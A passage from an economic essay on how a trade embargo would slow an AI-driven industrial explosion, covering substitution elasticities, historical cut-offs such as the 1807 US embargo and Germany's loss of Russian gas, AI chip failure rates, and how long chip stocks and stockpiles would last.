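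The example makes home production look easier than it would be, because it assumes existing plants can switch to making the tool immediately. A real country would first have to learn how to make the tool and build the machinery for it, all before its stockpile ran out.

Binder's full model shows a similar pattern for inputs that take more equipment to produce. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed ten times as much equipment per unit of output, growth at emergency utilisation would fall only from 0.79 to 0.77. The same change in oil and gas extraction would reduce it to 0.41, because the economy uses much more oil and gas than these metals.

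Robots and computing fall between these cases. According to the figures in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a tenfold rise in their cost would cut growth from 0.79 to 0.46, lengthening the doubling time from about ten and a half months to a year and a half. Binder writes that such a rise would not affect growth significantly. Growth would still be explosive, but considerably slower.

### How easily can one input replace another?

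In the worked example, every plant needs one tool, and parts and tools cannot substitute for each other. Real producers can often manage with less of a scarce good by using more of something else.

Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution. If an input becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to the others, and producers respond by using half a percent less of it relative to the others, the elasticity is 0.5. An elasticity of zero means fixed proportions, as in the worked example. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses a standard formula for this, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, to study how factories might replace machinery with cheap robot labour. The same formula can describe a missing import:

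Y = [sM^r + (1 − s)Z^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, M the supply of the import and Z the supply of everything else, all set to 1 before the embargo. The import's initial share of costs is s, and σ is the elasticity. If σ is 1, the formula becomes Y = M^s × Z^(1 − s). The next table shows how much output would remain after losing an import that accounts for 1 percent of costs, with the supply of everything else unchanged.

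| Elasticity | Output after losing 90% of the import | After losing 99% | After losing all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 32% | 3% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | 98% | 95% | 0% |
| 2 | 99% | 98% | 98% |

An embargo that lets through a tenth of the former supply reduces the country's output by 8 percent if the elasticity is 0.5, and by about two-thirds if it is 0.2. The import is equally cheap in both cases, so its price doesn't indicate how large the loss would be. The last column also shows that the import is essential at any elasticity up to 1, meaning that nothing can be produced without it.

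If an economy's supply of the import stays fixed while everything else expands, how far its output can grow depends on the elasticity of substitution between the import and other inputs. With an elasticity of zero, it cannot grow at all. At 0.2 its output can rise to about three times the starting level, and at 0.5 to a hundred times. At 1 or above, output has no ceiling. An elasticity of 0.5 might be high enough for a leader that only needs a few doublings to overtake its rivals, but at 0.2 its growth would stop before the second doubling.

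Jones and Tonetti found something similar when they modelled automation's role in past growth. In their model, tasks complement one another, so the slowest-improving tasks, which they call weak links, limit total output. When they assumed that no further tasks were automated, productivity growth fell sharply, even though machines kept improving rapidly at the tasks they already did.

Some materials are much easier to replace than others. Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment, though Binder estimates that motors and transformers would be about 1.3 times as large. Rare-earth magnets are harder to replace. Ferrite magnets store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy for their size, so designers can use them in motors only by making the motors heavier or weaker.

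Nobody knows the elasticity for most goods that an embargo might cut off. Economists usually estimate elasticities from small price changes, and Binder warns against taking the results too seriously when the change is very large. Binder was writing about a collapse in the cost of labour, but the warning applies just as much to a good that disappears from the market. Countries' losses in past cut-offs are more direct evidence.

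Returning to old production methods is another way to substitute. Using American tables going back to 1947, Binder found that the von Neumann growth rate had more than halved, because factories had saved labour by using more machinery, which takes longer to reproduce. With robots supplying cheap labour, some of the old methods would become attractive again. When Binder let the model use methods from five different years, growth rose substantially. Binder then included several other changes in how factories operate and reached a central estimate for growth of between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

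A country under embargo might therefore lose little by going back to older ways of making steel or aluminium. Robots and computing are the exceptions in Binder's calculation. Only the 2017 economy could produce them, so the model uses 2017 methods for both, whatever methods it uses for other goods.

### Would leading-edge chips be the bottleneck?

Readers disagreed about this when Binder posted the calculation on LessWrong. One commenter thought that doubling the output of the most advanced chips every year could be difficult with current technology, and that this was plausibly the main obstacle to doubling physical capital, but still expected a fairly fast industrial explosion.

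Binder replied that chips are too small a share of the necessary capital to hold growth back, even under pessimistic assumptions about their cost. Data centres account for only 0.5 percent of output in Binder's fast-growing economy, and all electronics for about 6 percent. Binder argued that the economy could compensate for long lead times by expanding the chip industry further in advance. In an economy growing at 0.59 a year, a fab that takes two years to build has to be large enough for an economy more than three times the size it was when construction began. The economy can build that far ahead if chips are a small part of the total.

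The commenter doubted that more spending could expand such a complex industry quickly enough and suggested that chips might become the bottleneck by the fourth doubling, if not the first. Binder had not studied chip production in detail and accepted that one of the model's broader industries could hide a problem.

*Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* supports the commenter's doubts. Its author, who spent more than three years building and deploying AI in chip fabs, estimates that if humanoid robots arrived tomorrow, output of chips below 7 nanometres would grow by 17 to 18 percent a year instead of 14 percent. Output would then take more than four years to double. The author calls the figure a guess from personal experience, and it covers only the next two or three years, when few fabs could open beyond those already under construction. The estimate is therefore better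 evidence about the start of an industrial explosion than about the later doublings.

Binder's argument about cost is convincing if a country can buy or build the machines for a fab. A chip industry that makes up half a percent of output could become several times as expensive without slowing growth much. But under an embargo, the country may be unable to get a lithography machine at any price, and then chips' small share of total costs doesn't help.

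Another reader asked whether the argument was about leading-edge chips or chips in general. The reader suggested that EUV lithography might be hard to expand rapidly, but that making more chips at older process nodes might be very feasible. The distinction matters under an embargo because older chips are the most obvious substitute for the ones a country can no longer get. They can do the same calculations, but they need more silicon and electricity for each one. If they made computing ten times as expensive, Binder's model would still give growth of at least 0.46 a year at emergency utilisation, before accounting for mining costs and construction lags. That figure assumes that robots also become ten times as expensive.

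Whether a tenfold penalty is pessimistic enough depends on how much computing an AI worker needs. Binder relies on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, and the plausible range for that estimate spans four orders of magnitude. In the LessWrong discussion, Binder acknowledged that a thousandfold increase in the cost of computing could be a strong drag on growth, but did not expect the cost to stay that high for long, because running AI keeps getting cheaper. Part of that fall in cost has come from better chips, which a country limited to older nodes would not have.

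## What have past cut-offs from trade cost?

Past cut-offs have usually cost a country a few percent of its income. The United States lost about 5 percent when it almost stopped trading in 1808, and Germany avoided a deep recession after it lost Russian gas in 2022. But neither country was growing explosively, and neither lost access to a machine that its industry needed to expand.

### The standard formula

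Economists often measure the gains from trade by asking how much real income a country would lose in autarky. Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012), in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*, showed that many widely used trade models give the same answer:

Loss = 1 − λ^(1/θ)

Here λ is the share of the country's spending that goes to domestic goods. The trade elasticity, θ, measures how readily buyers switch between foreign and domestic goods. If θ is 5, a 1 percent rise in the cost of importing reduces imports by about 5 percent relative to domestic sales.

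In 2000, imports made up 7 percent of American spending, including purchases between companies, so λ was 0.93. Arkolakis and colleagues used estimates of θ from 5 to 10. With θ at 5, the loss is 1 − 0.93^(1/5), or 1.4 percent of income, and with θ at 10 it is 0.7 percent. The simple formula doesn't hold for models with several industries or trade in parts and materials, but Arkolakis and colleagues also derived more general versions. In *The US Gains from Trade* (2018), Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare reviewed US estimates ranging from 2 to 8 percent of GDP.

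The formula assumes that no import is essential, which matters a great deal for an embargo. In the simplest model it covers, each country makes a single distinct good, and θ is the elasticity of substitution between those goods minus 1. That elasticity has to be greater than 1, so people who lose foreign goods are worse off but can always use more of something else. A fab that loses its supply of lithography machines can't do that. Even within the formula, the loss rises quickly as substitution becomes harder, and the American loss would be 7 percent with θ at 1 and 14 percent with θ at 0.5.

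### The American embargo of 1807 to 1809

Countries almost never stop trading completely, so direct evidence is rare. The United States came close in December 1807, when Congress banned American ships from sailing to foreign ports. During the Napoleonic Wars, the British navy was seizing American ships and forcing sailors into its service, and President Thomas Jefferson wanted to protect the ships and put pressure on Britain. Congress lifted the ban 14 months later, after opposition grew at home.

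Irwin (2005), in *The Welfare Cost of Autarky*, used monthly prices to estimate the cost of the US trade embargo of 1807–09. Exports of American goods fell from $49 million in 1807 to $9 million in 1808. Imports for domestic use fell less, from $85 million to $45 million, because ships already abroad could bring their cargoes home. Cotton, flour, tobacco and rice piled up in American ports, and their prices fell by about 27 percent, while the price of imported goods rose by about a third.

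Irwin valued the trade of 1807 at these new prices. The goods and shipping services that Americans had sold abroad would have been worth $66 million at home, while the imports they had bought would have cost $113 million. Americans would therefore have needed another $47 million to buy everything they had bought before. Irwin subtracted about $14 million, mainly to account for customs revenue on the goods that still arrived and for people switching to other products. That left a loss of $33 million, or 4.9 percent of national output.

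Irwin had no good data on how far producers and consumers had switched, so he estimated the loss as a range, from 4.2 to 5.5 percent. An earlier draft (Irwin 2001) had put it at 8 percent.

Even a loss of 8 percent is less than the 13 percent of output that came from exports and shipping. Irwin attributes the difference to continuing trade and to American producers starting to make goods that the country had previously imported. Philadelphia's workshops made more cloth, glass, soap and chemicals, but the national evidence for such a shift is weaker. One index of industrial production fell by 17 percent in 1808 as shipbuilding, flour milling and other trade-dependent industries shrank, while industries that competed with imports hardly grew. However, the index leaves out small workshops, where some of the growth may have happened.

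Nearly half of imports before the embargo were goods like sugar, coffee, tea and wine. East Coast producers could not easily replace them, but Americans could drink less coffee without producing less of anything else.

### Japan before and after 1859

Japan's opening to trade in the nineteenth century also provides evidence on what a cut-off costs. From 1639 its rulers allowed only a few Dutch and Chinese ships to trade each year. After an American naval squadron appeared in Tokyo harbour in 1853, Japan agreed to open its ports, which it did in 1859. Within seven years it had gone from near-autarky to almost free trade.

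Bernhofen and Brown (2005), in *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade*, asked how much more income Japan would have needed in 1851–53 to afford what it could have consumed with open trade. They took the goods Japan traded between 1868 and 1875, scaled them down to allow for economic growth, and valued them at prices from before the opening. At those prices, the imports were worth 0.22 gold ryō per person more than the exports. Estimates of Japan's output per person ranged from about 2.4 to 4.1 ryō, and they concluded that the gain was at most 8 or 9 percent of GDP. They call this an upper limit because the method ignores any rise in costs as workers and land moved into export industries such as silk and tea.

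Almost two-thirds of the gain came from woollen cloth and muskets, which made up only about a fifth of imports. Japan could not make these goods for itself, because it had no sheep and its weapons had barely improved for two centuries.

Bernhofen and Brown chose a period before Japan imported much foreign technology, to isolate the gains from exchanging goods. Machinery made up 0.7 percent of imports at the time. An earlier estimate, which covered years into the late 1870s and relied on urban wages, put the gain at up to 65 percent. They reject that figure, partly because it includes the effects of new technology, but they think trade's long-run effects on growth are probably much larger than the gain they measured.

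Isolation may have delayed Japan's adoption of new technology. Between the 1780s and 1840, inventions in the cotton industry cut the real price of cloth and yarn by three-quarters. Japanese workers were still spinning and weaving by hand when the country opened its ports to trade.

### Germany loses Russian gas

A more recent case is closer to a chokepoint embargo, because it involved losing one essential input from one supplier. Germany bought about 55 percent of its gas from Russia before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Less than two weeks after the invasion, the economist Rüdiger Bachmann and co-authors forecast that an immediate stop to Russian gas imports would cut German output by 1 to 3 percent in the first year.

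Many people thought this was far too optimistic. The head of the chemical company BASF warned that a stop could cause Germany's worst crisis since the Second World War, and Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it irresponsible to rely on such mathematical models. Most academic economists in an April survey expected a loss of 5 percent or less, but a study for a business association estimated nearly 13 percent.

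*Economic Consequences of a Sudden Stop of Energy Imports* (Krebs 2022) set out the pessimistic case. In its main scenario, losing Russian gas would leave Germany 32 percent short of its usual gas supply. Households and power stations could save some, but industry would have to cut its use by about half. Many manufacturers could not switch to another fuel within a year, so the shortage would directly cost 1.6 percent of GDP. A lack of basic chemicals and metals would then stop production further along the supply chain, raising the loss two to five times, to between 3.2 and 8 percent. Weaker demand would take off another 2 to 4 percent, for a total of 5.2 to 12 percent. If Germany could replace Russian gas more easily, Krebs expected a total loss of 3.2 to 7 percent.

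Russia began to cut deliveries sharply in June 2022 and shut its main pipeline to Germany at the end of August. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) reports that German GDP grew by nearly 2 percent in 2022, despite falling by 0.4 percent in the last quarter, and then stayed roughly flat until the autumn of 2023. Moll and Schularick had helped write the original forecast, so they were partly judging their own work. Nobody knows how fast Germany would have grown with Russian gas, but a 12 percent loss would mean it had been on course to grow by about 12 percent.

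Between July 2022 and March 2023, Germany lost Russian gas equal to 41 percent of its normal consumption. Other suppliers, including Norway and the United States, replaced most of it with extra gas equal to 33 percent of normal consumption. Users cut their consumption by 20 percent, which covered the rest and let Germany store more gas.

Industry cut its gas use by 26 percent. Output fell by nearly 20 percent in energy-intensive industries but only slightly in other industries. Moll and colleagues found no sign that shortages had spread through the supply chain, as Krebs had feared they would. Some firms imported the products that took the most gas to make. BASF, for instance, said it could move ammonia production to its plant in the United States and ship the ammonia to Germany.

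Krebs had modelled a stop in the spring, not the summer, and noted in July 2022 that a severe shortage had already become less likely. Moll and colleagues reply that Germany would have coped even with a stop in the spring. They calculate that its gas stores, which were about 65 percent full at the end of the winter, would still have been about 25 percent full without the Russian gas that arrived between April and August. They also estimate that mild weather explains less than 13 percent of the gas Germany saved in 2022.

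Government policy helped too. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, argued that the optimistic forecast depended on governments keeping price signals and incentives in place, which they do not always do. GDP does not capture all the harm. German real wages fell more in 2022 than in any other year since records began in 1950.

Germany's experience is only partly reassuring for a country under embargo. A general embargo would rule out two of Germany's main remedies, which were buying gas from other countries and importing goods made with foreign gas. A chokepoint embargo would also rule out both if it covered the final product as well as the missing input, for example both AI chips and the machines that make them.

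### How losses grow when an input is hard to replace

To follow the gas shortage through supply chains, Bachmann and co-authors used a model by the economists David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi that covers 30 industries in 40 countries and the rest of the world. They derived a short formula from it:

Change in national spending ≈ s × m + ½ × Δs × m

Here s is the share of national spending that goes to the input, Δs is the rise in that share after the shock, and m is the change in the natural logarithm of the input's supply. National spending includes consumption, investment and government purchases.

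For German gas, s was about 1.2 percent. A 30 percent fall in supply makes m −0.36. In one calculation, Bachmann and co-authors assumed that scarcity would quadruple the spending share to 4.8 percent, so Δs was 3.6 percentage points. The first term gives a loss of 0.4 percent and the second 0.6 percent, for a total of about 1 percent.

The first term is the same whether the input is easy or hard to replace. The second term grows when users have no good alternative, because they bid up the price and spend more on the input even though they get less of it. If the gas share had risen to 20 percent, the loss would have been nearly 4 percent. The gas share actually rose to about 4 percent, close to the original assumption.

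The table shows how steep the increase can be. It applies the elasticity formula from the previous section to an input that accounts for 1 percent of costs, with the supply of everything else unchanged.

| Elasticity | Output lost if supply falls 10% | If it falls 20% | If it falls 30% | If it falls 41% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 20% | 30% | 41% |
| 0.05 | 0.3% | 2.7% | 11% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 8% |
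| 1 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Moll and colleagues emphasise the case where gas supply falls by 20 percent, in which an elasticity of just 0.05 reduces the loss from 20 percent to 2.7 percent. But with the same elasticity, the loss is 25 percent if supply falls by 41 percent, the shortfall Germany would have faced without new suppliers. A little flexibility was enough largely because trade with those suppliers had already halved the shortage.

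Flexibility also increases with time and scale. Moll and colleagues point out that a glassmaker probably cannot convert a furnace from gas to oil overnight but may manage it within months. A whole economy is more flexible than a single factory because customers can switch to other products and producers.

### Would losing Taiwan's chips be similar?

Moll and colleagues think the German case holds lessons for a crisis over Taiwan because market economies adapt better than people expect. They add that an input's share of costs matters more when substitution is possible. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.05, losing 20 percent of an input reduces output by 4.5 percent if the input makes up 2 percent of costs, but by 2.7 percent if it makes up 1 percent.

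Advanced chips would probably be harder to replace than gas. Germany could turn to several other gas producers, but no other country has enough suitable fabs to replace Taiwan's. Buyers cut off from Taiwan could lose most of their supply, and a little flexibility keeps economic losses small only when the cut is much smaller than that.

A power station needs new gas every day, but a data centre can keep using the chips it already has. A chip cut-off would quickly hurt companies that build phones, cars and servers, but the supply of computing would at first stop growing rather than collapse. An estimate of only the first year's cost would therefore miss much of the damage to an economy that needs more computing every year.

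### From lost income to lost growth

In an economy growing by 60 percent a year, a one-off loss of 5 percent of output delays growth by about six weeks, which would barely affect a race between countries. Slower growth would do far more damage because the loss compounds. If having to make a missing tool at home cut growth from 60 to 30 percent a year, as in the previous section's example, the economy would be 65 percent smaller after five years than if it had kept trading.

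The estimates for the United States and Japan compare what people could afford with and without trade, so they leave out the effect on how fast each country could build new factories. The goods involved were also mostly for consumption. An embargo meant to slow an AI-driven economy would probably target chips and machinery, which can limit growth even when they are a small part of total output.

Past losses could also overstate the harm from a future embargo, because they reflect how slowly people adjusted. The American embargo of 1808 lasted only fourteen months, which left manufacturers little time to replace imports, and Irwin expects that they would have produced far more with longer to prepare. An economy that could redesign products and retool factories in weeks would face the higher costs for less time.

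Adjusting quickly to a cut-off is easiest when another source of supply already exists. German companies could import liquefied gas through Dutch terminals and ammonia from American plants that were already running. A country that lost access to EUV machines would have no second supplier.

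## How long would existing chips, factories and stockpiles last?

A country that lost its foreign suppliers would still have the chips in its data centres, the fabs on its soil and whatever parts and materials it had stored. Most of the chips would probably still work after five years. An advanced fab could have trouble operating within months, because it uses supplies that don't keep for long. Metals keep indefinitely, but an economy that doubled every year would use up its stockpile quickly.

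### How often do AI chips fail?

Large clusters of AI chips fail often. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common kind of AI chip, would have a failure about every 30 minutes. That comes to about 17,500 failures a year, or one for every six chips.

Few of these failures destroy a chip, and a restart fixes most memory errors. But training an AI model takes thousands of chips working in step, so a fault in one can stop all of them. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, it counted 419 unplanned stoppages in 54 days. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them and faulty high-bandwidth memory (HBM) caused another 72. Together, that is about nine faults a year for every hundred chips. Zeoli (2026) points out in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that Meta was counting interrupted jobs, though people often quote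 the figure as a 9 percent failure rate.

Zeoli also reports that operators of the Delta supercomputer in Illinois had to replace 0.36 percent of their Nvidia A100 chips a year and 0.82 percent of their newer H100s. Both rates are rough because they rest on just six replacements. Cui (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied the same machine and projected that larger systems would need 5 to 20 percent spare capacity to keep working through failures. A country would therefore have fewer chips available for work than it owned, even if almost none broke permanently.

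*ReviveMoE* (2026) reports more trouble at IBM, whose AI clusters had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month. Many of the failures needed repair by the vendor, which an embargo could make impossible. Operators could strip some broken servers for parts to fix others, but the number of working machines would fall faster than it does at Delta.

### Worn out or outdated?

Investors are arguing about how long AI chips last because the answer affects reported profits. A company spreads a chip's cost over the years it expects to use it, so a longer expected life means a smaller expense each year. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta assume chips last about five or six years, according to Fortune (2026). The investor Michael Burry thinks two or three years would be more realistic, and estimates that the longer assumptions could add more than $176 billion to reported earnings between 2026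 and 2028. Nvidia defends four to six years, the National Law Review reports. In 2025 Amazon shortened the life it assumes for some servers, while Meta lengthened its estimate.

One analyst in Fortune (2025) put the true economic life of an AI chip at one or two years, because Nvidia now releases new chips annually. That is an estimate of how soon a chip becomes outdated. Rajgopal (2026) explains in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that a chip can be economically obsolete while it is still running, because a newer one would do the same work for less.

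Cloud companies have kept chips in service for much longer than that. Google Cloud shut down its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after their launch, and Microsoft retired its V100s after eight. Zeoli notes that chip failure was not the reason in either case. Older chips do earn less. Amazon charged $4.10 an hour for an A100 in 2020, and one now rents for $1.02 to $1.58. But power and space cost only about $0.40 an hour, so it is still worth running.

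Under an embargo, old chips would become more valuable because their owners could not buy new ones. Something similar happened on a small scale when demand outran supply and the price of a one-year H100 rental contract rose 38 percent between October 2025 and March 2026. A country under embargo would keep using a chip as long as the chip's work was worth more than the electricity it used. Meanwhile, the country's rivals would be installing chips that do more computing per unit of power.

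### How many chips does each country have?

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The October 2026 estimate draws on customs records and includes the chips that China makes itself.

One H100-equivalent is computing power with the same peak speed as one H100 chip. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If each country's share was the same then, the United States had roughly 14 million and China 2 million.

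The Chinese figure is the less certain of the two. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An earlier Epoch AI count, of known clusters only, put China's share of the world total at 15 percent in May 2025 and the United States' share at about three-quarters. The Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch's cluster data and warned that the Chinese figures were lower bounds.

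As with factories, the location of a chip matters as much as its owner. American cloud companies have built many data centres abroad, and other governments could seize them or cut them off. Chinese companies rent computing power in other countries and could lose access to it overnight. Epoch's estimates for China leave out this rented computing power.

The United States could also put its existing chips to different uses. At the end of 2025, the five AI developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's total. Much of the rest ran other companies' models or the systems that select which posts and advertisements people see. Diverting those chips to AI research could give it a large one-time boost.

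### How fast would a fixed stock shrink?

If a constant fraction of chips fails for good each year and no new ones arrive, the stock shrinks exponentially:

S(t) = S0 × e^(−dt)

S0 is the number of chips at the cut-off, S(t) is the number still working after t years, and d is the annual failure rate. A low value for d is 0.01, slightly above the replacement rate for H100s at Delta. A high value is 0.24, the annualized lower end of IBM's monthly range if nobody can repair anything.

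The last column of the table shows the growth that the embargo would prevent, assuming the stock would otherwise have multiplied by 2.5 every year. The computing power that chipmakers add each quarter has grown at about that rate since 2024, according to Epoch AI.

| Years after the cut-off | Stock if d = 0.01 | Stock if d = 0.24 | Stock if growth had continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
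| 1 | 99 | 79 | 250 |
| 2 | 98 | 62 | 625 |
| 3 | 97 | 49 | 1,563 |
| 5 | 95 | 30 | 9,766 |

After three years at the high failure rate, the country has lost half its chips. But even at the low rate, it has only 6 percent of the computing power it would have had with open trade. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone will produce about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than all chipmakers combined had sold by the end of 2025. The gap is also larger than computing power suggests, because newer chips have more memory and faster connections. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when computing power grew 2.6-fold.

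The stock of computing may not keep growing 2.5 times a year. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch doubts that computing can keep growing at its recent pace unless AI speeds up the whole economy. But even if the stock would have grown by only 50 percent a year without the embargo, after three years the country would have less than a third of the computing it could have had.

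The formula also assumes that old chips fail no more often than new ones. That probably stops being true at some point, because power supplies, fans and network equipment age along with the chips. But most of today's chips are young. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the stock even if chips lasted forever. Those chips could run into the early 2030s before reaching the age at which Google and Microsoft retired theirs.

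### Getting more work out of the same chips

Better software lets a fixed stock of chips do more. Epoch AI compares two programs that run AI models on the same Nvidia system. Each chip produces 1,920 tokens (word fragments) a second with one program and 9,228 with the other. Epoch AI also reports that the cost of getting a given level of performance from an AI model has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Cheaper and faster chips account for part of the decline, so a country with a fixed stock should expect a smaller fall.

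If better algorithms halved the computing needed for each task every year, a country with 97 percent of its chips left after three years could do nearly eight times as much work as before. Rivals with the same algorithms could also do eight times as much work with each chip. Better algorithms would therefore help the country keep growing, but they would give it an advantage over its rivals only if it could keep the algorithms secret.

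AI might also speed up the search for better algorithms. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe a feedback loop in which AI systems write software for better AI systems, which then do the same, without new hardware. Each cycle could be quick, since training a new model takes about three months, while building a fab takes years. They think the loop could let the same chips do about ten trillion times as much before it reached physical limits.

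Whether progress would accelerate depends on how much harder each improvement is to find than the one before. If doubling research effort more than doubles software efficiency, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last. In an earlier study, Davidson and Houlden estimated that doubling the effort yields 1.2 doublings of efficiency, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

The pace of software progress depends heavily on how many times efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort to date. In a simple model, AI does all the research, its effort rises in step with software efficiency, and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. If the number is 1.2, each doubling takes 11 percent less time than the one before, and a thousandfold improvement takes about three years. If it is 0.8, each doubling takes 19 percent longer, and the same improvement takes about 12 years.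 Davidson and colleagues put the chance that software alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 50 percent, but say the true chance is lower because their analysis leaves out obstacles such as regulation and conflict.

The main objection is that AI researchers need chips for experiments as well as for thinking. If better software gave a laboratory a million times as many AI researchers, they would all have to share the same chips to test their ideas. The elasticity formula used earlier for a missing import also applies here. Suppose thinking and experiments each make up half the cost of research, and the computing power for experiments stays fixed. With an elasticity of 0.5, research could run at most twice as fast as before, however many researchers there were. With an elasticity of 0.8 the limit would be 16 times, and at 1 or above there would be no limit.

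One reply is that more efficient software reduces the computing each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Researchers can also test many ideas on small models first. But some ideas work on small models and fail on large ones, and testing on a large model uses a big share of the chips. Epoch expects that companies could keep doing research and training new models with a fixed amount of computing, but it calls growth in computing the key physical trend behind progress in AI.

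Past experience can't show whether algorithms would keep improving without rapid growth in computing power, because the two have improved together. A country under embargo could probably count on several more years of better software, but relying on that progress to keep accelerating would be much riskier.

### What would stop a fab first?

A country with working fabs could keep adding chips after the cut-off, but it would need to build new fabs to increase the number it adds each year. Suppose its stock of chips has tripled in the past year, from 33 to 100, and make the favourable assumption that its own fabs made all the new ones. If they keep making about 67 a year, the stock reaches 167 after one year, 233 after two and 300 after three. Annual growth therefore falls from 67 percent in the first year to 40 percent in the second and 29 percent in the third.

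The fabs would also need supplies to keep running, and photoresist might run out first. It usually lasts between a few months and a year in cold storage, after which it may not print fine lines reliably. Buying five years' supply in advance would waste money, so the country would have to learn to make its own.

Gases are less of a problem. Fabs can get nitrogen from the air and make hydrogen locally. The lasers in DUV machines need neon, which doesn't degrade in storage. When war shut down Ukraine's two main producers in 2022, the world lost about half its supply of neon for chipmaking, but fabs kept running by using stored gas, recycling it and finding other suppliers. Liquid helium is harder to store because it slowly boils away, and a shipping container holds it for only about six weeks. The United States produces plenty of helium, while China imports most of what it uses.

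Machines also wear out their own parts. The reactive gases in an etching machine eat away at its lining, and tin collects on the mirror nearest the light source in an EUV machine. A fab can buy spares in advance, but it has to guess which parts will fail. Many companies can make a simple ring or liner, but very few can make an EUV mirror. A fab with 20 identical machines could take one apart each year to keep the rest running, losing about a twentieth of its original capacity each time.

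The toolmaker's engineers would be the hardest to replace. They visit fabs to find faults, realign machines and install new software, and they can draw on what their company has learned from every other machine it has sold. ASML may also be able to disable its machines remotely. According to press reports in 2024, it could do this to the EUV machines in Taiwan.

Two Chinese companies have lost the support of American toolmakers, with very different results. The first, the memory maker Fujian Jinhua, was preparing to start mass production when the United States blocked sales to it in October 2018. American engineers left within days, and the fab stopped work within months. The company eventually recovered, and Epoch expects it to have meaningful capacity for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by 2030.

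The second was Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), which makes flash memory. American toolmakers withdrew their engineers in October 2022, after the United States restricted support for advanced Chinese fabs. YMTC cut jobs and delayed its expansion, but it kept producing and later sold more advanced chips than before. It had experienced staff and a working production line, both of which Fujian Jinhua lacked.

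YMTC's success is only weak evidence of how fabs would fare under a stricter embargo. The company could still buy machines and parts from Japanese and Chinese suppliers, and flash memory needs less precise lithography than AI processors do. No fab has ever had to run EUV machines without ASML's help, so nobody outside the industry can say with confidence whether one could do so for months or years.

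### How long did China's stores last?

Huawei has already tried to rely on a stockpile of foreign parts. In 2024 it obtained about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through a shell company, in violation of American export controls. The wafers contained more than 2.9 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating in Huawei's Ascend AI chips, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). Huawei's best chip that year, the Ascend 910C, used two dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

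China also stockpiled 13 million stacks of foreign HBM. Samsung shipped 7 million of them in December 2024, between the announcement of American controls and their enforcement. Patel and colleagues calculated that the stockpile was enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. They expected the HBM to run out by the end of 2025 and the dies by the middle of 2026. Epoch thinks that some HBM was left at the start of 2026 but that Huawei will use it up by the end of the year.

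The stockpile therefore lasted about two years. That was useful while Chinese companies learned to make their own HBM, but it provided little computing power. An Ascend 910C is equivalent to about 0.8 of an H100, so 1.6 million of them would provide only as much computing power as about three weeks of Nvidia's production in 2026.

Stored parts can become outdated too. Most of the HBM from Samsung came in 16-gigabyte stacks, but Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT needs 24-gigabyte stacks. Huawei could use the old stacks only if it kept making an older chip.

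Chipmaking tools are better to stockpile because a tool keeps producing chips for years. Chinese companies have bought them on a huge scale. Huawei bought almost none in 2022 but spent $7.3 billion on them in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest customer. According to Patel and colleagues, the Chinese memory company CXMT bought several years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected the United States to restrict its purchases.

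Slow coordination between governments allowed Chinese companies to stockpile chipmaking tools. The United States usually exempts Japanese and Dutch companies from its controls on these tools and leaves their governments to impose their own. Those controls often come six months later, if at all, and Chinese customers place rush orders in the meantime. Patel and colleagues report that many important suppliers have been earning well over 40 percent of their revenue from China.

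### Minerals keep, but service does not

The United States has a National Defense Stockpile of minerals and metals, but it disposed of most of it after the Cold War. The stockpile was worth about $42 billion in 1952, in today's money, and less than $1 billion in 2021. In 2023 the Defense Department said it held some germanium but no gallium, a metal used in radar, fast electronics and LEDs. Congress provided $2 billion for the stockpile in 2025, and in February 2026 the government announced a separate reserve for manufacturers, with planned funding of about $12 billion.

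Gallium would be easy to store. It melts at about 30 degrees Celsius, but it is stable and keeps for decades in a sealed plastic bottle. If it picks up impurities, a refiner can remove them. The United States uses about 20 tonnes a year, so even at $1,000 a kilogram, ten years' supply would cost about $200 million. If use doubled every year, the same stockpile would last only three years.

A country cannot store lithography service in the same way. It could stockpile spare mirrors and lasers, but it couldn't predict which faults it would need to fix. It could train its own engineers while trade was still open, and it could hire former ASML staff. They could keep the machines aligned and carry out many repairs. Once the spare parts ran out, they would need new ones from the same foreign suppliers.

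## How much of its chip industry has China replaced since 2022?

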